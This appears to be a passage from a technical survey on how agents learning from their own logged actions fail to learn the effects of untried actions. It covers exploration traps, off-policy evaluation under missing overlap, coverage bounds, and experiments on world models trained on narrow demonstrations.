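Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, prove a similar result for a single agent that plans ahead and may experiment. The agent's behaviour eventually settles on an action that is best given its beliefs. Those beliefs include only models of the world that correctly predict everything the agent observes while taking that action.

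Battigalli and colleagues give the example of an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are green or yellow in unknown proportions. Each round, the agent bets on a colour and finds out only whether it won. If it always bets on black, it wins a third of the time and never learns how the other balls divide between green and yellow, although yellow might win two thirds of the time. An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities is especially likely to stay with black. Battigalli and colleagues call such familiar actions "certainty traps". Caution can therefore prolong ignorance, because an agent that avoids an action whose effects it doesn't know will not learn them.

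### Why exploring for reward is not enough

The agent loses reward in all these traps. An agent can avoid them and earn nearly the maximum reward, yet still know very little about effects that don't change its reward.

Suppose the controller's reward depends only on air quality, not on the temperature in the neighbouring room, and the controller is given that the mean air-quality scores of its two actions sum to 1.3. If it starts with the fan and the scores are good, it can work out that the vent is worse without ever opening it. It makes the right choice every hour, but its log contains no information about how opening the vent affects the temperature next door. The known sum doesn't provide that information because it relates only the air-quality scores.

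Slivkins and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm does well in self-identifiable problems only because these problems are easy. In these problems, any algorithm keeps its regret low if it stops taking an action once it has established the action's mean reward and found it inferior. They regard this as a minimal requirement for a reasonable algorithm, since repeating such an action would neither improve reward nor reveal anything new about it. Repeating the action could still reveal new information about side effects, but an algorithm that meets the requirement stops collecting that information once it has settled the question about reward.

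Algorithms that explore deliberately have a milder version of this problem. A standard one, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), adds a bonus to each action's average reward and takes the action with the highest total:

$$
\text{average reward of } a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}}
$$

N(a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a so far, and C sets the strength of exploration. The bonus is large for actions with few trials, so the algorithm returns to them from time to time. If we ignore the noise, with C = 0.5 and mean scores of 0.5 for the vent and 0.8 for the fan, the controller would open the vent roughly 15 times in the first 1,000 hours. It would open it roughly 38 times in the first million hours and reach the hundredth opening after about 340 billion years.

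This is excellent for reward, since no algorithm can do better than logarithmic regret in general, but poor for learning about side effects. If the neighbouring room were cold in about 30 percent of hours under either action, then after a million hours the agent could estimate this share to within 0.1 percentage points for the fan, but only to within about 15 points for the vent. If the vent caused serious damage once in every 1,000 openings, there would be a 96 percent chance that none of the 38 openings caused any. If the effect depends on the weather, the 38 openings also have to cover all kinds of weather.

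A planning agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule may stop experimenting completely. Fudenberg and Levine note that if such an agent believes the world is stable, the value of further experiments for its future reward almost always falls to zero as evidence accumulates. This doesn't include the value of knowing about the neighbours. The agent would continue to measure side effects if it chose at random in a fixed share of hours, but its regret would then grow in proportion to time, so it would be a worse learner by the usual standard.

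Training for reward can make agents give up exploration even earlier. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models (3 and 7 billion parameters) on five-action bandit problems. The trained models earned about as much reward as the standard algorithms, but they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon exploration too soon and permanently miss the best action. Some had learned to imitate UCB, and these often earned more than UCB itself because they dropped actions after a few poor results. The training episodes lasted only 50 rounds, which leaves little time to benefit from exploration. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) similarly describes language models that settled on the best action they had found so far and tried hardly any new ones after the first 10 steps.

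### How one observation changes later data

An agent's early results affect its later log, which makes it hard to tell how much any one result mattered. Data attribution is the study of how much a training example changed what a model learned. Most methods assume that the rest of the training data would have been the same without that example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) examines what happens when the learner collects its own data.

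Suppose the controller that considers only the true function and the decoy gets a first fan score of 0.9. It keeps running the fan and records another 999 scores, which average about 0.8. If the first score had been 0.2, the controller would have switched to the vent for good, and those 999 fan scores would not exist. If we instead change only the first score in the record and keep the other 999, the fan's average hardly moves and the controller still prefers the fan, so the first score wrongly seems unimportant.

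Rege calls the first method replay and the second intervention, and studies what happens when the learner gives a past observation slightly more or less weight. The effect under intervention equals the average effect under replay plus a term for how the new weight changes the data the learner later collects. Rege proves that replay can't determine this second term in general. Even if we knew how the altered learner would turn out on every possible later log, and how likely the original learner was to produce each log, we still wouldn't know how likely the altered learner was to produce it.

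The effect is identifiable under stronger conditions. The learner must influence later situations and rewards only through its actions, and we must know its update rule and its action probabilities. Any sequence of events that could happen to the altered learner must also have been possible for the original one (overlap). We can then reweight the recorded sequences. If the altered learner would take a recorded action with probability 0.6 and the original took it with probability 0.3, that step doubles the weight of the sequence.

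The first of these conditions fails if the environment responds to the learner's internal state in an unknown way, for example if customers hear that a recommendation system has changed and start using it differently. Replay is a good approximation when the learner changes only a little after each observation and keeps all its action probabilities well above zero. The greedy controller meets neither requirement. After a first fan score of 0.9, it has zero probability of opening the vent in the next hour, so we can't tell from its log what it would have learned after a score of 0.2.

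## How much overlap is needed, and what assumptions can replace it

A vent controller that sometimes keeps the vent shut at high carbon dioxide has overlap, so its owner can identify the vent's effect from a long enough log. The required length depends on how often the controller does this and whether the owner wants the effect over a single hour or a whole day.

### Weighting rare actions

Suppose the controller shuts the vent at random in 5 percent of the hours with high carbon dioxide. In 1,000 such hours it does so 50 times, and the neighbouring room is cold in 15 of the 50. To estimate how many of the 1,000 hours would be cold if the vent were always shut, inverse propensity weighting counts each shut hour 20 times, because it stands in for itself and for 19 hours with an open vent. The 15 cold hours become 300, or 30 percent. Tamano (2025), in *DOLCE*, gives the general formula:

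$$
\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_i\mid x_i)}
$$

Here π_log is the policy that produced the log, π_new is the policy we want to evaluate, and y is the outcome. With known propensities and overlap, the estimate is right on average, but it may be very noisy. If p is the propensity for "shut", q is the true share of hours that are cold when the vent is shut, and n is the number of logged hours, the variance of the estimate is (q/p − q²)/n, which grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. The table shows how noisy the estimate is for 1,000 hours when q is 30 percent.

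| Propensity for "shut" | Shut hours expected | Weight of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 | 2.3 points |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20 | 7.7 points |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 17 points |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 55 points |

The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, or roughly n divided by the average squared weight. In the table it equals the number of shut hours, so with a propensity of 0.01, a log of 1,000 hours has an effective sample size of about 10.

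Analysts often cap large weights to reduce the noise. With a propensity of 0.01 and a cap of 20, the standard error falls from 17 points to 3.5. But the estimate centres on 6 percent instead of 30, because each shut hour gets a fifth of its correct weight.

If the propensity is zero, every weight in the log is zero, so the formula returns 0 percent cold hours for both the draughty building and the warm-air building. This happens to be correct for the draughty building.

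A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions for the new policy and corrects them with the model's weighted errors on recorded cases. With overlap, the estimate converges to the right answer if either the propensities or the model is correct. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, tested this on simulated patients who might stop taking an obesity drug. Estimates from four models spanned 0.66 percentage points of weight loss, and the correction reduced that spread to 0.03 points, but only for the kinds of patients who sometimes stop. Where an action never occurs, there are no recorded errors to correct the model with, and Tamano notes that the estimate then keeps the model's errors about that action.

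### Ten steps in a row

Many questions about agents concern a series of actions. If an agent takes an alternative with probability 0.05 at each step, the chance that it does so ten times in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. A log that gained one ten-step sequence a day would take about 28 billion years on average to record one such case, which would then get a weight of about 10 trillion.

Less extreme questions run into the same problem more slowly. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. If the step weights r are independent and follow the same distribution, as Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, point out, the average squared weight after T steps is

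$$
E[w_T^2]=\left(E[r^2]\right)^T
$$

Suppose the logging policy shuts the vent in 30 percent of hours and the new policy would shut it in 50 percent. The average squared importance weight is 1.19 for one step and 5.7 for ten, so 10,000 recorded ten-step sequences give about as much information as 1,750 collected under the new policy. For 50 steps the average is about 6,100, and 10,000 recorded sequences give less information than two collected under the new policy.

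An analyst can avoid multiplying weights if the recorded situation contains everything that matters for what happens next. The analyst can then learn from single hours what a shut vent does in each situation, and chain these predictions to cover a whole day. The log no longer has to contain the whole sequence, but it must still contain every situation along the way. After nine hours with the vent shut, the air may be far staler than in any recorded hour, because the controller would have opened the vent long before.

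### The price of a logging policy fixed in advance

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, work out how bad this can get. They assume a finite number of situations S and actions A, and episodes of H steps. The logging policy may choose at random, but somebody has to fix it before seeing any data and without knowing how the system behaves. The learner then has to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best, with a failure probability below δ. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs is at least proportional to

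$$
\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}
$$

The proof uses a system like a combination lock. At each of ten positions, one of four actions leads to the next position, and the other three end the attempt with no reward. The correct action at the last position gives an average reward of either +0.2 or −0.2, with noise of standard deviation 1. The learner has to decide whether opening the lock is worthwhile. There are 11 situations, counting the one after a failed attempt, so the exponent is 10.

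A policy that chooses uniformly at random opens this lock once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof imply that 21 million episodes are not enough. The lock would open about 20 times in those episodes, and the average of 20 such noisy rewards can't reliably distinguish +0.2 from −0.2.

A learner that can choose each attempt after seeing the last one, and knows that the system is a lock, can keep the actions that worked and change the one that failed. This takes at most three failures per position, or 30 in total. About 70 openings are then enough to determine the sign of the reward with 95 percent confidence, so the learner needs about 100 episodes instead of more than 21 million. A learner that doesn't know it faces a lock needs more, but Xiao and colleagues cite algorithms for active exploration that need only polynomially many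 episodes for any system of this kind.

No other logging policy has a better worst case than the uniform one. If the policy takes some actions more often than others, the lock may require the actions it takes least often, and A^H becomes the product, over all positions, of one divided by the smallest propensity at that position. If the smallest propensity is 0.05 at each of ten positions, the product is again about 10 trillion, and if it is zero at any position, the product is infinite. A nearly optimal logging policy doesn't help either, because an agent that never tries the lock loses at most 0.2 but its log contains nothing about the lock.

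The bound is much lower if there are few situations or few steps. With four situations instead of 11, the exponent falls from 10 to 3, and the constants in the proof give about 1,300 episodes. Less data is also needed if an experimenter can put the system into any situation and try any action there, as in a simulator. In that case, doubling the lock's length multiplies the required data by roughly 15, whereas it multiplies the bound for the fixed logging policy by a million.

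Xiao and colleagues' theorem is about finding a good policy, but it also applies to effects, because finding a good policy in the lock means learning the effect of one sequence of actions compared with doing nothing. The theorem is a worst-case result, and many real systems tolerate mistakes better than the lock does. A building, for example, doesn't return to its starting state after one wrong action.

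### Covering one policy or all of them

Coverage coefficients measure how well a particular log suits a particular question. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the coefficient for a target policy as

$$
C=\max_{h,\,x,\,a}\frac{d_h^{\text{target}}(x,a)}{d_h^{\text{log}}(x,a)}
$$

where d_h(x, a) is the probability that a policy is in situation x and takes action a at step h. If the controller shuts the vent in 1 percent of the hours with high carbon dioxide, and a new policy would reach such hours equally often but always shut it, C is 100.

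When C is measured for the best policy, the survey reports that a number of samples proportional to S·H²·C/ε² is enough to find a policy within ε of the best. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the logging policy. C can also be finite but exponentially large, so this bound can be exponential too. In the ten-position lock with uniform logging, C is about a million for the policy that opens the lock.

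Jiang (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, treats the difference between covering a single policy and covering all policies as a key concept in learning from logs. To cover all policies, the log must contain enough examples of every situation and action that any policy could reach. *A Tutorial* (2025) calls this difficult to satisfy and gives the example of Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy.

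An effect compares two policies, so the log has to cover both. It always covers the policy that produced it, with a coefficient of 1. An owner who only wants to compare using the vent with keeping it shut therefore needs coverage of one more policy, but finding the side effects of anything the agent might do requires coverage of all policies.

When there are too many situations to list, even good coverage may not be enough, because the learner has to generalise between them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proves that learning efficiently from logs in this setting requires either restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the model than ordinary prediction does. It also shows that the gap between learning from a log and learning by acting can be arbitrarily large.

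### Avoiding actions instead of learning about them

Pessimistic algorithms get by with coverage of a single good policy. They subtract a penalty from each action's estimated reward, and the penalty is larger for actions with less data. A simple version is

$$
\text{average reward of } a-\frac{c}{\sqrt{N(a)}}
$$

This algorithm penalizes rarely tried actions, whereas UCB gives them a bonus. Suppose the log contains 400 uses of the vent with an average score of 0.5, and four uses of the fan with an average of 0.8. With c = 1, the penalty lowers the vent's score to 0.45 and the fan's to 0.3, so the algorithm chooses the vent. An action with no data gets the lowest possible score.

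This is sensible if mistakes are harmful and nobody can collect more data. But the fan's score of 0.3 is low because the fan has only four trials, so it isn't an estimate of the fan's effect. Anyone who read it as one would conclude that the fan is worse than the vent, when all the evidence suggests it is better. If the agent acts on these scores, its next log will contain even less data about the fan.

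The exponential bound holds for every algorithm, including pessimistic ones. Xiao and colleagues add that the promising results on standard benchmarks almost always come from data collected by a noisy version of a nearly optimal policy, a way of collecting data that they consider unrealistic. Such data suit pessimistic methods because they cover good behaviour well.

### Extending a model into the gap

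If the log doesn't cover the alternative, the simplest substitute is to assume that one formula holds both inside and outside the gap. Suppose another controller always opens its vent by at least 60 percent. The neighbouring room is cold in 18 percent of hours at an opening of 60 percent, in 24 percent at 80 and in 30 percent at 100. A straight line through these points reaches zero at a shut vent, so opening the vent fully would add 30 percentage points of cold hours. But a curve that stays at 18 percent for all openings below 60 would also fit the log exactly, perhaps because cold air from the windows accounts for those hours, and the effect would then be only 12 points.

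A formula based on physics or biology gives better grounds for choosing a curve, but it can still be slightly wrong. Cao therefore adds an unknown error of at most ε to the formula and reports every answer compatible with the data and that limit. If ε is zero and the data determine the formula's parameters, there is a single answer. As ε grows, the range of answers widens until it is as wide as it would be without the formula.

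In Cao's simulation, patients who had lost a lot of weight without side effects never stopped the drug after six months, so the log had no data on what stopping would do to them. The assumed mechanism was a model of energy balance, with parameters informed by these patients' weight before and during treatment and by similar patients who did stop. With no error allowed in the mechanism, the model failed a statistical check in every simulated data set. At every allowed error size that passed the check, the range of estimates contained the true answer. An extrapolation without a mechanism missed the true answer by 0.5 percentage points of weight loss.

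Cao's check needs new data. If patients of a previously unsupported kind later begin to stop, their results give a lower bound on ε, but they can't show how large it is for patients who still never stop.

Tamano makes up for missing overlap by using earlier situations. Suppose the controller opens the vent above 1,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. An hour after a reading of 800 ppm, the level is sometimes above 1,000 and sometimes below, so both actions occur after the same earlier reading. Tamano weights the recorded hours by the probability of each action given that reading, and proves that the resulting estimate is right on average if the prediction model's error depends only on the earlier reading and the action. With the vent shut, the model's error after a given earlier reading must therefore be the same whether the current carbon dioxide level is high or low. This assumption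 can't be checked from the log, which contains no hours with high carbon dioxide and a shut vent.

### Ranges instead of single answers

A weaker assumption is that outcomes don't change too quickly between similar cases. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, start from a case that the data cover well and assume that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. This gives a range for every case outside the data:

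$$
\mu(\text{covered case})-L\cdot\text{distance}\;\le\;\mu(\text{uncovered case})\;\le\;\mu(\text{covered case})+L\cdot\text{distance}
$$

The hours just below 1,000 ppm are the nearest ones in the data with the vent shut. Suppose 10 percent of them are cold, and that with the vent open, 30 percent of hours are cold at every level above 1,000 ppm. We assume that with the vent shut, the share of cold hours changes by at most 5 percentage points per 100 ppm when the weather, the heating and the number of people stay the same.

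| Carbon dioxide | Cold hours if the vent were shut | Effect of opening it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ppm | 10% | +20 points |
| 1,100 ppm | 5% to 15% | +15 to +25 points |
| 1,500 ppm | 0% to 35% | −5 to +30 points |
| 2,800 ppm | 0% to 100% | −70 to +30 points |

Near the threshold, we know the vent makes the room colder. From 1,400 ppm on, we can no longer be sure of the direction of the effect. At 2,800 ppm the assumption no longer helps, and the range is the same as in the proof with the two buildings.

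The conclusion depends on L. The log can show that a proposed L is too small, if outcomes change faster than that in the covered cases, but it can't show that any L holds in the gap. For example, the share of cold hours could jump at 1,200 ppm if people in the office start opening windows because the air is stuffy. Koo and colleagues therefore vary L to see at which value the conclusion changes. They applied their method to pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to several types of pesticide were strongly correlated there, so the data contained few cases with high exposure to one type and low exposure to another. For one poorly covered reduction in exposure, the ranges led to a different conclusion about the risk than a standard analysis that assumed overlap.

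Sometimes no assumption about smoothness is necessary, because few cases lack overlap. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, assume only consistency, no confounding and outcomes between 0 and 1. They estimate the effect where there is overlap and use the best and worst possible values elsewhere. The width of the range equals the share of cases without overlap.

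Suppose a controller opens the vent at random in 80 percent of all hours, and there the log shows that opening it adds 25 percentage points of cold hours. In the other 20 percent it always opens the vent, and 30 percent of those hours are cold. The effect in the second group lies between −70 and +30 points, so the average over all hours is

$$
0.8\times 25+0.2\times(-70\text{ to }{+30})=+6\text{ to }{+26}\text{ points}
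$$

The range is 20 points wide and excludes zero, so the owner knows that the vent makes the room colder on average. The owner still doesn't know what the vent does in the 20 percent of hours when it is always open. For an agent that never varies its action, the method returns the full range of 100 points.

An unconfounded log helps here because bounds on an action's effect can then exclude zero. Susmann and colleagues point out that the classic worst-case bounds, which allow for confounding, always include it.

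Sequences of actions widen the ranges further, because both the immediate reward of an untried action and the situation it leads to are unknown. In *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2024) bound a new policy's total reward over a sequence, allowing for hidden confounding as well as missing overlap. Where the log never contains the new policy's action, the lower bound assumes the worst possible reward and a move to the worst possible situation, and the upper bound assumes the best of both. They prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 90 percent of the one before, the total reward can be anything from 0 to 10. For a policy that always takes actions missing from the log, the bounds cover this whole range.

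### Asking a smaller question

Another option is to replace the question with one that the log can answer. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, consider policies that multiply the odds of an action by a chosen number δ. If p is the current probability of opening the vent, the new probability is

$$
\frac{\delta p}{\delta p+1-p}
$$

With δ = 0.5, a controller that opens the vent 95 percent of the time would open it 90.5 percent of the time. The new policy takes only actions that already occur in the log, so no overlap condition is necessary. But if p is 1, the new probability is also 1 for every δ. For the controller that always opens the vent at high carbon dioxide, the shifted policy is the same as the current one, so the effect of the shift is zero by construction, whatever shutting the vent would do.

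The same caution applies to trimming, which drops cases without overlap from the analysis. Koo and colleagues note that researchers sometimes call this "moving the goalposts". The answer may be reliable, but it applies only to the cases that remain, and the dropped cases may be the ones that prompted the question.

Comparing two new policies can also be easier than evaluating either one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) studies AI agents that choose between software tools. If two policies would use an untried tool equally often in the same situations, its unknown results cancel out when we subtract one policy's value from the other's. We can then tell from the log which policy is better without knowing how good either one is. This doesn't work if only one policy uses the untried tool. In five test runs with gaps in the log, the gain of a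 policy that abstained wherever data were missing was never identifiable, and the range of possible gains was 0.21 wide on average.

### Mechanisms that depend on few variables

The most ambitious substitute for overlap is the assumption that only a few variables affect each part of the world. Suppose ten on/off switches describe a building. A narrow log will contain few of their 1,024 combinations. But if each switch's next state depends on only three of the ten, the log needs only the eight combinations of those three for each switch, or 80 in total. An agent could then predict what happens in a combination of all ten that it has never seen.

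Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, prove a result of this kind for world models. It has four assumptions:

- The recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the laws of the environment stay the same when the agent's goal changes.
- Training finds the correct mechanism for every part of the state, at least for inputs in the training data. The model can also recognise which regime it is in, such as free movement or contact between objects.
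- Each mechanism depends on only a few variables.
- In every new combination, the inputs to each separate mechanism have already occurred in the training data in the same regime.

Under these assumptions, the total prediction error is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors of the individual mechanisms. As these errors shrink with more data, predictions for new combinations become correct too.

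In the vent example, the neighbouring room's temperature might depend only on the vent, the weather, the heating and the door. If so, the log must include hours when the vent was shut but the weather, heating and door position were the same as in the hours when it was open. These shut-vent hours are a valid comparison even though carbon dioxide was low in all of them.

However, we can't establish from the log that the mechanism has this form. The controller sets the vent by the carbon dioxide level, so the two always change together. A mechanism in which the room's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, the weather, the heating and the door fits the log equally well and has equally few inputs, so a preference for few inputs doesn't help us choose between them. This second mechanism predicts that shutting the vent at high carbon dioxide wouldn't change the room's temperature, whereas the first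 predicts the same share of cold hours as at low carbon dioxide. We choose the first because we know that draughts cool rooms and carbon dioxide doesn't.

Nam and colleagues present their result as conditional and don't claim that a model can find the right mechanisms from an expert's behaviour alone. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which requires that training separate the effect of an action from the effect of the situation in which the agent always takes it. In their experiments, current world models often failed on new combinations of familiar states and actions.

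## Experiments on world models trained on narrow behaviour

Nobody can rerun a past moment in the real world with a different action, but in a simulator an experimenter can save the state, run one action, restore the state and run another. This gives both potential outcomes for the same moment, which the experimenter can compare with a world model's predictions. Several research groups did this in 2026 with models trained on narrow behaviour.

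### How a predictor can ignore the action

Suppose a world model receives the carbon dioxide level and the vent's position and predicts whether the neighbouring room will turn cold. In its training data, the vent is always open when carbon dioxide is high. The model could learn that the room turns cold 30 percent of the time at high carbon dioxide, without using the vent's position. It would fit the data from high carbon dioxide as well as any model can. But it would also predict 30 percent for high carbon dioxide with the vent shut, which implies that the vent has no effect there.

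Nam and colleagues describe this failure in general form. Let z be the state of the environment, π_E(z) the action an expert always takes in that state, and T* the true rule for what happens next. The degenerate predictor is

$$
\hat T(z,a)=T^{*}(z,\pi_E(z))\quad\text{for every action }a
$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action a. In a deterministic environment, this predictor still makes no errors on the expert's data, and neither does the correct model, so the data can't determine which of the two a network will learn. That depends on the network and the training method, and we can find out only by testing trained models.

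Nam and colleagues built a benchmark called AnyGoal. It has four base tasks, in which an expert pursues a fixed goal, and eight variants with the same physics but a different goal. In the base task Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. In the variant Avoid-T, it has to reach a corner without touching the block. They confirmed with statistical checks that the positions and actions in each variant are individually familiar from the base task. Their combinations are rare there. In Push-T, for instance, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it.

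The models learn only from the base tasks. A planner then uses them to search for actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal. With LeWorldModel, which makes predictions from camera images, the planner succeeded in 85 percent of Push-T episodes but 27 percent of Avoid-T episodes, even though Avoid-T requires only moving around.

A related model, Sensorimotor World Model, succeeded in 85 percent of episodes on both tasks. It has the same type of encoder and predictor, but it is also trained to predict the action taken between two successive states. This objective adds no data about untried actions, but it seems to make the degenerate solution less likely, at least for simple movement. The model's success rate still fell to 32 percent on Stack-T, where the agent must turn the block the opposite way and lay it across the target.

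Nam and colleagues separately tested how sensitive LeWorldModel is to its action input. They kept a training state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's goal left little choice of action, as we would expect if the model partly ignores its action input there. They caution that low sensitivity doesn't prove a prediction wrong. Next to a wall, for example, several actions may really have almost the same result.

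According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), most benchmarks measure task success or image quality and don't check whether predictions change correctly with the action.

### What happens when the model gets the true state

A model that works from images can also fail because it misreads an unfamiliar scene. To rule out this cause, Nam and colleagues trained three predictors on the true physical state, such as exact positions and angles. The table gives planning success for one of them, and the other two show the same pattern.

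| Base task | Success | Variant without contact | Success | Variant with contact | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move between two rooms | 100% | Follow a new route | 100% | – | – |
| Push-T | 92.7% | Avoid the block | 100% | Stack-T | 70.7% |
| Insert a peg | 74.0% | Move around the box | 92.0% | Pull the peg out | 16.7% |
| Move a cube | 30.0% | Move only the gripper | 95.3% | Grip the cube by its edges | 18.7% |

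Planning stayed about as good or improved in free space, but got worse wherever the agent had to handle an object. In free space, an action moves the agent in roughly the same way everywhere, so a model can apply what it learned in one place to another. But the effect of a push depends on exactly where and at what angle the agent touches the block. Free movement therefore comes closer to meeting the condition that each mechanism depends on few variables.

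However, planning success is a lenient test of a model. When the task changed from moving the cube to moving only the gripper, prediction error rose to 14 times its base level, yet planning success tripled. Many routes lead to a goal in free space, and the planner needs to find only one.

The drop from 74 to 17 percent can't be attributed entirely to combinations missing from the training data. Pulling a peg out may be harder than inserting it, even for a model trained on plenty of suitable data, and Nam and colleagues use the variants only for testing. To isolate the effect of the data, we need to train the same model with and without alternative actions and test both versions on the same task.

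### Adding simulated alternatives to demonstrations

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) reports an experiment with a small model that both proposes actions by imitation and predicts their results. The data are 206 human demonstrations of Push-T, totalling 25,444 steps. The model receives the true physical state along with an image, so errors in perception have little effect.

To produce alternatives, Pandya restored the simulator to every fourth recorded state and replayed the next eight actions with random changes. This gave 6,013 short branches totalling 48,104 steps. Pandya used the branches only to teach the model the effects of actions, never as behaviour to imitate. In each of 15 training runs, the models trained with and without branches started from the same parameters and received the same number of updates.

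| Average over 15 runs | Demonstrations only | With branches |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, recorded actions | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Prediction error, random actions | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation with true cost | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Excess cost of the chosen plan | 7.56 | 2.77 |
| Task coverage, acting by imitation | 72.1% | 71.4% |
| Task coverage, policy-restarted search | 43.8% | 78.4% |

(The two error rows aren't comparable with each other. Error on recorded actions is for the whole state over 15 steps, and error on random actions is for the block alone over 10 steps.)

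On recorded actions, the versions with and without the branches were practically equal, so testing only on held-out demonstrations would give no reason to prefer either. On random actions, the branches cut the error by about 70 percent. Without them, the model did slightly worse than a reference with an error of 0.023 that used the outcome of doing nothing as its prediction.

In the ranking test, each model scored the same 256 candidate action sequences in each of 1,911 states, and the simulator supplied their true costs. The branches brought the model's ranking much closer to the true one. They also reduced the excess cost, which is the true cost of the model's top-ranked sequence minus that of the best available sequence.

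The last two rows concern whole episodes. Task coverage is the largest share of the target that the block fills during an episode, and is unrelated to coverage of the data. In policy-restarted search, the model first proposes 12 steps by imitation. A planner randomly varies this proposal, scores 256 candidates with the model's predictions, and carries out the first action of the best one. It then starts again from a new proposal.

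With demonstrations only, the same trained model reached 72 percent coverage by imitation but only 44 percent when a planner used its predictions to search for actions. The planner kept choosing actions whose effects the model predicted badly. With the branches, search reached 78 percent coverage.

Another experiment traced the remaining weakness to the model's scoring of candidate plans. Coverage rose by a further 12.2 percentage points when the simulator, rather than the model, scored the candidates. Using the simulator's states only to generate the proposals brought no detectable gain. Even with the branches, the model greatly overestimated the progress of the chosen plans, predicting an average of 10.9 pixels when the actual average was 1.2. Choosing the best-scoring of 256 candidates favours the ones that the model overrates.

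### Why better ranking need not beat imitation

A separate policy that Pandya trained only to imitate the demonstrations reached 78.3 percent coverage. The model with branches and search reached 78.4 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to +3.4 points.

The planner filled more than 95 percent of the target in 33 percent of episodes, compared with 23 percent for the basic imitator. But this advantage disappeared against a more carefully tuned imitator. In a smaller comparison with five runs, a stronger imitation method, Diffusion Policy, succeeded 16.7 percentage points more often than the planner. The planner also had the advantage of replanning after every action, whereas the basic imitator took four actions between observations.

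Pandya found something similar in a simulated door-opening task. Adding data from a noisy expert reduced the excess cost of the model's choices by about 40 percent and raised the planner's success rate from 79 to 88 percent, but a policy that imitated the expert opened the door 99 percent of the time.

An imitator can succeed by copying good actions without knowing what other actions would do, so success at a task is weak evidence that an agent has learned the effects of its actions. A model may also become much better at predicting these effects without giving the agent a clear advantage over imitation.

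### More varied actions or more varied states

Pandya notes that the branches change the range of both states and actions in the data. After eight altered actions, the block may be in a position that never occurs in the demonstrations. Part of the improvement could therefore come from training on new states rather than on different actions in the same state.

In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used simulated linear systems to vary how much actions differ within a given state, while keeping the overall spread of actions and the distribution of states fixed. Their policy's action is the sum of a part that depends on the state and a random part with standard deviation σ. As σ grows, the state-dependent part shrinks to compensate.

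When σ was zero, the model predicted well for the policy's own actions but badly for others. As with the heated room under one fixed controller, the data determined only the combined effect of state and action. As σ grew, predictions for other actions improved, and so did planning. At least in these systems, the lack of variety in actions is enough to cause the failure.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much error a small σ can hide. Suppose there is one action variable, and the model's prediction is wrong by d times the difference between the action and the policy's average action in that state. The average squared errors are

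$$
\text{policy's own actions: } d^2\sigma^2,\qquad
\text{actions with standard deviation 1: } d^2
$$

A model's error on varied actions can be 1/σ² times its error on the policy's own data, or 100 times when σ = 0.1. This shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce one.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, nearly made the same separation with neural networks that learn from images. They restored a simulator to a recorded state, ran both the recorded action and an alternative, and trained the model on the difference between the two outcomes. All the starting states came from the existing data, but the alternative actions could lead to new states.

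One test environment has four hidden zones in which the same action has different effects. A standard model reached goals in another zone 35 percent of the time. Adding 60 percent more data (about 1.2 million steps) from the same behaviour raised this to 38 percent. Adding 1,024 pairs of trials, which required about 0.5 percent more interaction, raised it to 48 percent.

The pairs improved predictions only for the kinds of action they included. Wu and colleagues scored predicted action effects on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess. When the pairs differed only along certain directions of action, the model scored 0.64 for those directions and 0.10 for the rest. When the pairs covered all directions, it scored about 0.68 for both groups.

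More varied states alone may not help. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, trained the same predictor on three sets of 100,000 simulated steps: an expert's actions, the expert's actions with added noise, and a uniform sweep of the workspace. Adding noise left the error in predicted states about the same as with the plain expert data, but made predictions of action effects about 16 percent more accurate in one task and 48 percent in the other. The uniform sweep gave the worst results on both measures, probably because 100,000 steps are too few to cover the workspace.

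### When more of the same data does help

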